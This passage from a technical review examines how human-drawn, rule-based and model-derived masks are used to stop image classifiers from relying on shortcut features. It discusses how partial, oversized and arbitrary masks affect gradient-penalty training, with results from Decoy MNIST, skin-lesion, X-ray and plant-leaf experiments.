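| Pairs of class and feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
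| Answers, including checks | 6,600 | 50,000 |
| Working time | 83 hours | 625 hours |
| Working time per image | 5.7 s | 1.8 s |
| Time to draw one box per image | 102 hours | 2,491 hours |

The number of answers collected for the smaller dataset is uncertain. Five answers for each of 1,160 pairs would be 5,800 before the checks, but Singla and Feizi also report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, which is only 1,160 in total. If the higher figure is right, collecting the judgements for the smaller dataset took nearly as long as drawing boxes would have. The method saves time when more images are added to the same classes, because they need no new judgements. Unlike boxes drawn around objects, the judgements also reveal shortcuts.

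However, one wrong judgement affects every image that the unit marks, and the wording of the question can cause such mistakes. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. Singla and Feizi therefore changed the definition.

The masks are also less reliable for spurious features than for core ones. In the larger study, workers checked a sample of the 260 images that most activated each unit. The heatmaps were consistent for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. Workers did not check images ranked below the top 260. Even a consistent heatmap may cover only part of the feature or extend onto the object.

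### Training on masks from learned features

Singla and colleagues mostly avoided the spurious masks in training. They combined the core masks for each image into one and penalised gradients everywhere else. They also tried adding random noise outside the core region during training. They measured core accuracy, which is accuracy when the test images have noise everywhere except in the core region. These are averages of four runs of a ResNet-50:

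| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Core accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% |

The penalty alone raised core accuracy by 2.4 points, not much more than the standard deviation of about two points between runs. Training with noise helped more, but the test uses the same kind of noise, so part of that gain may come from the model learning to ignore noise. The test masks also come from the same units as the training masks, so a feature that those units mislocate would be masked wrongly in both training and testing.

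Heo and colleagues used the masks on a smaller problem, with six classes and about 600 images. Their main measure was relative core sensitivity, which is high when noise on the object harms accuracy much more than noise elsewhere. The gradient penalty raised it from 47.9 to 52.5, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the penalty with a search for the worst change to the irrelevant region gave a sensitivity of 65.0 and an accuracy of 94.6%. Because both methods used the same masks, the loss must account for much of the penalty's weak result.

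### Locating an artefact after finding it once

A shortcut without a unit of its own can still correspond to a combination of units. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) used such combinations to locate artefacts, which are irrelevant objects or marks such as rulers and plasters.

A person first has to find the artefact, with help from software that groups images with unusual attribution maps or displays what each unit responds to. The person then labels some images that contain it. A linear classifier learns to tell their activations from those of other images, and its weights form a vector h. If a(x) is the list of activations for a new image, then

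$$
s = h\cdot a(x), \qquad R = h\odot a(x)
$$

The score s estimates whether the artefact is present, and R splits the score into a contribution from each unit. Tracing these contributions back through the network to the pixels gives a heatmap, and thresholding the heatmap gives a mask.

One of their examples is a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side. The images are scaled so that all hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a younger child's hand, and the network used the letter's size as a clue. Inspecting the units revealed this shortcut, but grouping the attribution maps didn't.

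Pahde and colleagues then fine-tuned three networks with the automatic masks and a version of the gradient penalty that a network can't satisfy by shrinking all its gradients equally. They tested the networks on X-rays with an "L" pasted in from another image:

| Network | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Attribution on the "L" without penalty | Attribution on the "L" with penalty |
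|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62.2% | 65.7% | 29.6% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

Accuracy on the original X-rays changed by no more than 0.3 points. The gains were small, and VGG-16 was still almost 13 points less accurate with the pasted letters than on the originals. Some of that gap could come from letters that covered useful parts of the hand. The researchers also fine-tuned only the last layers, which may limit how much a network can change. The pasted letters came from the same automatic masks, so the test would have missed any part of the "L" that the masks missed.

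The process can be repeated for other artefacts. On skin lesions, the researchers penalised ink markings first, then plasters, then rulers, and kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the shortcut. Attribution on plasters fell from 45.5% to 35.0% in the first round, before the penalty covered them, perhaps because the artefacts share features inside the network. It fell to 16.8% in the second round. No new shortcuts appeared, although the researchers warn that they might if more of the network were retrained.

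### Faster labelling, but uncertain masks

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reduce the labelling work further. They fit h to a few known examples and rank the other images by score. A person inspects only the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, then the program fits h again. This can also find mistakes in existing labels, as when the highest-scoring chest X-rays with no pacemaker label did contain pacemakers.

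Generating the mask automatically is harder than finding the image that needs it. The researchers tested this by adding a timestamp to gut images and a black surround, like the view through a microscope, to skin images. Activations from the middle layers located the timestamp best, while those from earlier layers were better for the surround. Even the masks from these layers overlapped poorly with the surround, because the networks responded mainly to its circular edge and not to the whole black area. A developer would probably need a few hand-drawn masks to choose the right layer. The main tests of the gradient penalty used the true masks, so they don't show how well the automatic ones work in training.

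The software can also miss a strong shortcut because it searches for unusual behaviour. If a network uses the timestamp for most images of a disease, that behaviour is normal for the network. The researchers therefore had to examine its typical strategies as well as its outliers. An expert still has to decide whether a strategy relies on a shortcut or on valid but rare medical evidence.

### Masking whatever the last model used

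In the find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues, each new model has to avoid whatever the earlier ones relied on most. Let M<sub>c</sub> mark every gradient entry that is at least c times as large as the largest one for the same example, and let θ<sub>t</sub> be the weights of the model from round t. The masks start empty and grow each round:

$$
A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\left[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\right]
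$$

Ross and colleagues often set c to 0.67, which usually marked 2% to 5% of the entries. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the gradients no longer change.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, trained with λ<sub>1</sub> raised from 1,000 to a million, had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected when no other rule works. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had lower training accuracy but did better on the test set without those measurements.

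More rounds aren't always better. The second model recovered ordinary accuracy on Decoy MNIST, but by the last round, some of its predictions depended on the swatches again, probably because the masks had spread to the digits and the penalty discouraged using either. The penalty can also discourage both the shortcut and the real evidence in the first round if a model uses them together, because the procedure masks whatever has a large gradient.

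Choosing among a handful of models takes a person less time than masking thousands of images, but training accuracy is a poor basis for the choice, since it is higher for models that use the shortcut on both Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer. Ross and colleagues suggest reviewing examples on which the models' predictions differ. This works if some examples contradict the shortcut, but not on Toy Color, where the two accurate models always make the same predictions. In a test on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible, while test accuracy was unstable, so an expert would have had no obvious model to choose.

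### When a rule cannot mark the shortcut

Masks made by a rule, like other "ignore this" masks, cover only the shortcuts that someone has found. Salient ImageNet examines the five top-ranked features per class. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so there are probably others ranked below fifth.

Other shortcuts have no separate location that a mask could mark. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images. A mask over the colour would also cover the digit, so they penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the 2017 gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. For X-rays made artificially brighter, Pahde and colleagues penalised the network's use of the direction h in its internal activations, which requires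 only a yes-or-no label for each image.

A feature can also be irrelevant in one example and essential in another. Singla and colleagues found a unit that seems to respond to mountains. It is spurious for the classes "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano", so workers had to judge each feature separately for each class. Even within a class, a spurious feature can help. A flame isn't part of a matchstick, but it may be the best evidence of one when the flame is too bright for the stick to be visible.

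Sometimes the obvious rule, such as ignoring race, is wrong for every example. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and measured how often the networks recommended prison for people who did not reoffend. The rate was 47% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Hiding the race column barely changed the rates (44% and 23%), because other columns, such as age, also differ between the groups. The researchers then trained the network to give race more importance, and the rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of overall accuracy. The rates varied by up to four points between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

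## What missing, partial and wrong masks do to the model

Masks made by people, models or rules all contain mistakes, and the damage depends on the kind of mistake. In theory, leaving a few pixels of a shortcut unmarked can make the whole mask ineffective, although small convolutional networks have performed well with half-marked shortcuts. Marking some real evidence as irrelevant often does less harm if similar evidence remains elsewhere in the image. With some methods, even masks unrelated to the input can raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the masks worked as intended.

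### Four kinds of fault

The examples here are "ignore this" masks for coloured patches beside skin lesions:

| Fault | Example | What the gradient penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the shortcut is unmarked | The mask covers half of the patch | Shrinks gradients on the marked half only |
| A second shortcut is unmarked | The mask covers the patch but not the photograph's dark corners | Discourages use of the patch and leaves the corners free |
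| Relevant evidence is marked as irrelevant | The mask overlaps the lesion | Shrinks gradients on part of the lesion too |
| The mask is unrelated to the input | The mask falls on a random piece of skin | Shrinks gradients that don't matter, which may smooth the network |

With a "use only this" mask, a region that is too large leaves shortcuts unpenalised, and one that is too small penalises evidence.

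### One unmarked pixel out of 16

A linear model shows how serious the first fault can be. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper.

Suppose that a shortcut has the same value s in each of 16 pixels, like the grey swatch in Decoy MNIST. If the model gives these pixels the weights w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>16</sub>, the shortcut adds s·c to the output, where c is the sum of the weights. Every way of dividing c among the pixels gives the same predictions. Weight decay favours an even division, which costs

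$$
\lambda_2 \cdot 16\left(\frac{c}{16}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda_2 c^2}{16}
$$

Now suppose the masks cover 15 of the 16 pixels. The model can move all of c to the uncovered pixel, which leaves its predictions unchanged and makes the mask term zero. Only the weight decay penalty rises, from λ<sub>2</sub>c²/16 to λ<sub>2</sub>c². Since λ<sub>2</sub> is usually small, this does little to prevent the move.

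More generally, let u be the number of unmarked pixels, and let Λ be the total strength of the penalty on each marked pixel's squared weight. The lowest cost at which the model can keep using the shortcut is

$$
\frac{c^2}{\dfrac{16-u}{\Lambda+\lambda_2}+\dfrac{u}{\lambda_2}}
$$

With c at 2, λ<sub>2</sub> at 0.0001 and Λ at 1,000 (about what one confidently classified example contributes when λ<sub>1</sub> is 1,000), the costs are:

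| Pixels marked | Cost of keeping the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000025 |
| 8 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 0.0004 |
| 16 | 250 |

Almost all of the deterrent comes from marking the last pixel. A second shortcut has the same effect as an unmarked part of the first. If another 16 pixels also have the value s, masking the first 16 completely only doubles the weight-decay penalty, from λ<sub>2</sub>c²/32 to λ<sub>2</sub>c²/16. An annotator can fix a partial mask by enlarging it, but someone has to discover a second shortcut before anyone can mark it.

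### Masks that are too large

A mask that covers the whole shortcut and some of the evidence can do much less damage, because the model can rely on redundant evidence outside the mask, just as it can rely on the unmasked part of a shortcut. Suppose the real evidence is spread evenly over 100 pixels, and the mask overlaps ten of them. The model can move the weight to the other 90, which raises the weight-decay penalty from λ<sub>2</sub>c²/100 to λ<sub>2</sub>c²/90, or by 11%.

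Real evidence isn't always so redundant. A short stroke at the top can be all that separates a 9 from a 4. If "ignore this" masks cover all of the useful evidence, the label loss favors using that evidence while the mask term penalizes it. With a strong penalty, the model either guesses or uses an unmarked shortcut. Annotators should therefore draw "ignore this" masks slightly too large, except where small but important evidence lies close to the shortcut. For "use only this" masks, enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly changed the results with the energy loss.

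Even a few faulty masks can harm a model. One mask on a confidently classified example can remove a shortcut from a linear model, so one wrong mask can remove valid evidence. A network with hidden layers is less sensitive to a single mask, but developers with few masks usually give each one more weight, which magnifies any errors. Checking every mask is practical when there are only 50.

Masks unrelated to the input have a simpler effect on the linear model. If each mask marks every feature with the same probability q, the expected mask term is

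$$
q\,\Lambda \sum_d w_d^2
$$

This is ordinary weight decay on all features. It can improve accuracy on new data, but it carries no information about which features are shortcuts.

### Half masks and unrelated masks on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich and colleagues tested incomplete and arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST. The incomplete masks covered half of the correct region. The arbitrary masks were rectangles of 15 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the swatch and the digit.

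They compared six methods. Three are variants of the same penalty, applied to input gradients, to Grad-CAM maps, or to influence functions, which use second derivatives to estimate how changing a training example would change the model. The others are CDEP, HINT and the counterexample method. For HINT, the masks mark the digit or garment instead of the swatch. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from networks that scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing without masks:

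| Method | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, half | Digits, correct | Clothing, arbitrary | Clothing, half | Clothing, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
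| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

With the gradient penalty, half masks gave nearly the full benefit on digits and about three-quarters of it on clothing. This is much better than the 16-pixel calculation suggests, probably because the network was convolutional. Its five-pixel filters are wider than the swatch, so it can't easily suppress one half of a uniform grey square while using the other. The fully connected network of Ross and colleagues, which can ignore single pixels, might do worse with the same masks.

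Friedrich and colleagues found that with incomplete masks, the Grad-CAM penalty lost about half of its benefit on digits, and the counterexample method lost most of its benefit on both datasets. They explain the counterexample method's loss by noting that a counterexample made from a half mask still shows the other half of the swatch, and that the original image also stays in the training set. These results don't support their conclusion that incomplete masks are nearly as good as correct ones for all of the methods.

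On clothing, rewarding attention to half of the garment with HINT raised accuracy by 21 points, while rewarding attention to all of it had no effect. Mask quality can't explain this odd result, which may be a matter of tuning.

Arbitrary masks should not change accuracy. With the gradient penalty, any change was within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points on digits and 4.4 on clothing). With the influence-function penalty, accuracy fell sharply and varied enormously between runs, probably because some networks did no better than chance.

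CDEP failed this test in the opposite way. On digits, it gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones. The researchers consider using CDEP worrying if the content of the feedback makes no difference. On clothing, correct masks helped about six points more than arbitrary ones, but the standard deviation with arbitrary masks was nearly five points.

These arbitrary masks are a mild fault because the edges of a digit image are mostly blank. The experiment didn't include masks over the digit itself, so it doesn't measure the harm from marking real evidence as irrelevant.

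### A loss designed for imprecise masks

Another approach is to build tolerance for annotation mistakes into the loss. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) addresses three problems with human masks: people draw borders inexactly, they stop marking once they have marked enough to justify the label, and their marks are binary while attribution maps are continuous. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator explains the label "wild nature" by circling some wildflowers but misses another. A loss that treats everything outside the circles as irrelevant would train the network to ignore that flower.

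Let F<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the annotator marks pixel i as relevant, and let C<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the annotator marks it as irrelevant. Both are 0 for an unmarked pixel. Let H = F − C, and let K<sub>i</sub> be 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. If S is the attribution map, the loss is

$$
L = \max\left\{0,\; \left\|(B-H)\odot K\right\| - \alpha\right\} + d\big(S\odot K,\; h(F,C)\odot K\big)
$$

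Here B is a yes-or-no version of the map, with 1 where the attribution is at least a and −1 elsewhere. The function d measures distance, and h turns the marks into a continuous map. The loss deals with the three problems as follows:

- **Inexact borders.** The network pays nothing in the first term until the mismatch exceeds α. In the second, h softens the marks by blurring them, either with a fixed filter or with filters that it learns during training. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, for example, would turn a row of marks 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0.
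- **Missing regions.** Multiplying by K removes every unmarked pixel from both terms, so the network can use the missed wildflower without a penalty.
- **Yes-or-no marks.** The first term converts the attribution map to yes-or-no values, and the second converts the marks to continuous ones. A search finds the threshold a that agrees with as many marked pixels as possible. A smooth function then replaces the threshold so that the network can train on the result.

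Because the loss tolerates missing regions, it never penalises a shortcut in the background if annotators mark only the object. The 2017 gradient penalty treats unmarked pixels in the same way, but it loses this tolerance when someone converts an object outline into an instruction to ignore everything else. That conversion is safe only if a blank area means "irrelevant" rather than "not considered". Annotators can remove the ambiguity by marking some regions as relevant and others as irrelevant, and leaving the rest blank.

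Gao and colleagues report better predictions and attribution maps on gender classification and scene recognition. They also derive an upper bound on the error of a network trained with their loss.

*DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later found little advantage for RES when it tested the method on single CT slices against two methods that compare attribution maps with masks directly. RES had an AUC of 77.9% for pancreatic tumours, against 76.4% for both other methods, and 65.8% for lung nodules, against 62.3% and 58.4%. The standard deviations over five runs were between 10 and 17 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also used a fixed blur, so it didn't test the learned filters, and it set α to only 0.001, which probably allowed very little mismatch.

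### Several annotators and missing slices

A second annotator may notice what the first one missed. *MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) trains on several people's masks and uses a generative model to deal with errors and gaps in them. It reports better predictions than earlier methods on two medical imaging datasets. Three people who each missed a given region 20% of the time would all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but people tend to overlook the same things. Three sets of masks also take about three times as long to draw as one.

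Annotators usually outline a tumour on only a few slices of a 3D scan, so most of the volume has no mask. Zhao and colleagues fill in the missing masks with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Their method generates each missing mask several times and gives it less weight in the loss where the versions differ. A faster network then learns to predict these differences, so that the method doesn't have to generate every mask repeatedly.

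They compared this with the same kind of 3D network trained without masks and with the annotations used directly:

| Training | Pancreas, AUC | Pancreas, IoU | Lung, AUC | Lung, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 96.8% | 38.8% | 97.6% | 14.3% |
| Annotations used directly | 96.5% | 36.9% | 96.6% | 31.5% |
| Filled-in and weighted masks | 99.6% | 51.2% | 98.6% | 33.3% |

Direct supervision didn't improve AUC on either task, while filling in and weighting the masks raised it by one to three points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from filling in the slices and how much from the weights. The pancreas result has a serious weakness because the scans with tumours came from one dataset and the healthy scans from another, so a network could score well by recognising differences in how the scans were made. The lung result is more convincing because all the scans came from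 the same dataset.

### Skin lesions with only the patch marked

The skin-lesion experiment of Heo and colleagues involves masks that are accurate as far as they go. They mark the coloured patch and nothing else, and the researchers acknowledge that the masks don't specify every misleading pattern in the photographs. The table gives accuracy for three groups of images, averaged over three runs. The last column, which isn't from their paper, is the average of the two groups without patches:

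| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Worst-change search and penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

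The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch by 11.2 points but lowered it on cancers by 16.4 points. That could be a very bad trade for a screening tool, since missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. But the results for cancers are noisy, with standard deviations of 6.6 points without the penalty and 11.3 with it.

A successful correction should produce some of this trade-off. About half of the harmless lesions have a patch and none of the cancers do, so the absence of a patch doubles the odds of cancer. A network that uses patches is more likely to classify a lesion without one as cancer. If it stops using patches, it will classify more of these lesions as harmless, so it will make fewer mistakes on harmless lesions and more on cancers. The average for the two groups changed by less than three points, so the penalty mostly changed which mistakes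 the network made.

Partial masks may also have contributed. Heo and colleagues note that the photographs with patches tend to show lesions at a smaller scale, which may make those photographs easier to classify even without using the patch. If scale predicts the label, it is a second shortcut that the masks do not mark.

In another test that supports this, they replaced the patches in the test images with the average colour. With interval bounds, accuracy on these images fell from 98.5% to 81.6%, so the network had still been using the patches. But 81.6% is well above the 68.4% the network reached on harmless lesions that never had a patch, which suggests that something else in the patched photographs also gave away the label. The result is tentative because accuracy on the altered images had a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

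The other possible cause is over-smoothing, which would make the network less sensitive to the lesion as well. Adding a search for the worst change raised the average without patches from 65.2% to 70.0%, which would fit with the penalty alone having suppressed some useful responses. The researchers also tuned weight decay for the gradient penalty but not separately for most of the other methods, so the network trained with the penalty may differ from the one trained on labels alone in its weight decay as well as its use of masks.

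Photographs of plant leaves help distinguish between the two explanations because their masks mark the entire background as irrelevant. The task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and the shortcut is in the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues tested the networks on images with a plain background. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worse class from 54.8% to 68.2%, but average accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 72.4%. Accuracy on the better class must therefore have fallen from roughly 88% to 77%.

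A similar trade-off appeared even with complete masks, so partial masks can't be the only cause. The attribution maps suggest over-smoothing here too, because with the penalty alone the network responded only to a small part of the leaf. Combining the penalty with interval bounds raised accuracy to 80.1% on the worse class and 81.7% on average.

### When irrelevant masks help as much as human ones

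If some of the benefit comes from smoothing or extra regularisation, wrong masks should sometimes work as well as right ones. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found that they did in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a photograph. These models often guess from the question alone, such as answering "yellow" whenever they are asked the colour of a banana. Methods such as HINT, which use human marks on the photographs, had improved accuracy on test questions where the usual guess is often wrong.

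Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human marks with irrelevant or random ones, and accuracy improved by about as much as it had with the human marks. They concluded that the training had worked as regularisation, which made the models depend less on patterns in the questions. A simple regularisation method that needed no marks performed nearly as well as the best methods.

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks with masks of the relevant region, including masks on medical images, and tested them on data that differed from the training data. The masks often improved accuracy, but the networks whose attribution moved closest to the marked region didn't reliably improve the most. They suggest that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always have a particular location in the image.

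In visual question answering, the shortcut is in the words of the question, where a mask on the photograph can't mark it, so it isn't surprising that the mask's position made little difference. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut does have a location in the image, the gradient penalty gained about 20 points from correct masks and only about three from arbitrary ones.

The Waterbirds-100 results of Rao and colleagues are stronger evidence that the content of masks can matter. They tested a B-cos network on images of waterbirds on land. Its predictions matched the bird more often after training to use the area inside the boxes, and matched the background more often after training to use the area outside them. Smoothing alone can't explain why the same boxes moved the predictions in opposite directions.

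The findings of Viviano and colleagues are stronger evidence against using attribution maps to measure success than against using masks to train the model. They are consistent with the results for vision transformers, where how much the maps improved didn't predict how much accuracy improved.

### Controls with shuffled and random masks

A developer can test whether the content of the masks matters by training the same network with deliberately wrong ones. This takes computing time but no extra annotation. A good comparison would include networks trained with

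1. the correct masks
2. masks of the same size and shape, moved to random places that don't contain the shortcut
3. masks that mark everything as irrelevant, to measure the effect of general smoothing
4. no masks, but with weight decay tuned as carefully as for the others.

Shuffling the masks, so that each image gets another image's mask, is even simpler because it preserves their sizes, shapes and usual positions. But it only works if the shortcut moves around. On Toy Color, every mask is the same, so shuffling changes nothing. On Decoy MNIST, shuffled masks still cover the four corners where the swatches appear. In a linear model that is equally confident about every example, shuffling has no effect because the mask term depends only on how often the masks cover each pixel. A developer who saw equal gains from shuffled and correct masks might wrongly conclude that the masks didn't matter.

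A network that relies on a shortcut has large gradients in the shortcut region, so at the same λ<sub>1</sub>, correct masks produce a much larger mask term than random masks in a blank part of the image. Random masks might then seem useless only because the penalty was weak. The fairest comparison would tune λ<sub>1</sub> separately for each kind of mask, trying the same number of values for each.

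The developer can then compare the gain from correct masks with the gain from random ones, on images where the shortcut misleads the model. In the digit experiment of Friedrich and colleagues, the two gains differed by 16.6 points for the gradient penalty but only 0.4 for CDEP. Both gains also need reporting, because the difference overstates the benefit of correct masks when random masks do harm. For the influence-function penalty, the difference was 42.3 points, more than twice the improvement from correct masks.

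Comparisons between correct and arbitrary masks need more than a few runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gradient penalty's gain from arbitrary masks is about −5 to +11 points. Correct masks were clearly better, with a gain of 19.9 points, but the experiment can't rule out that general regularisation produced as much as half of that gain.
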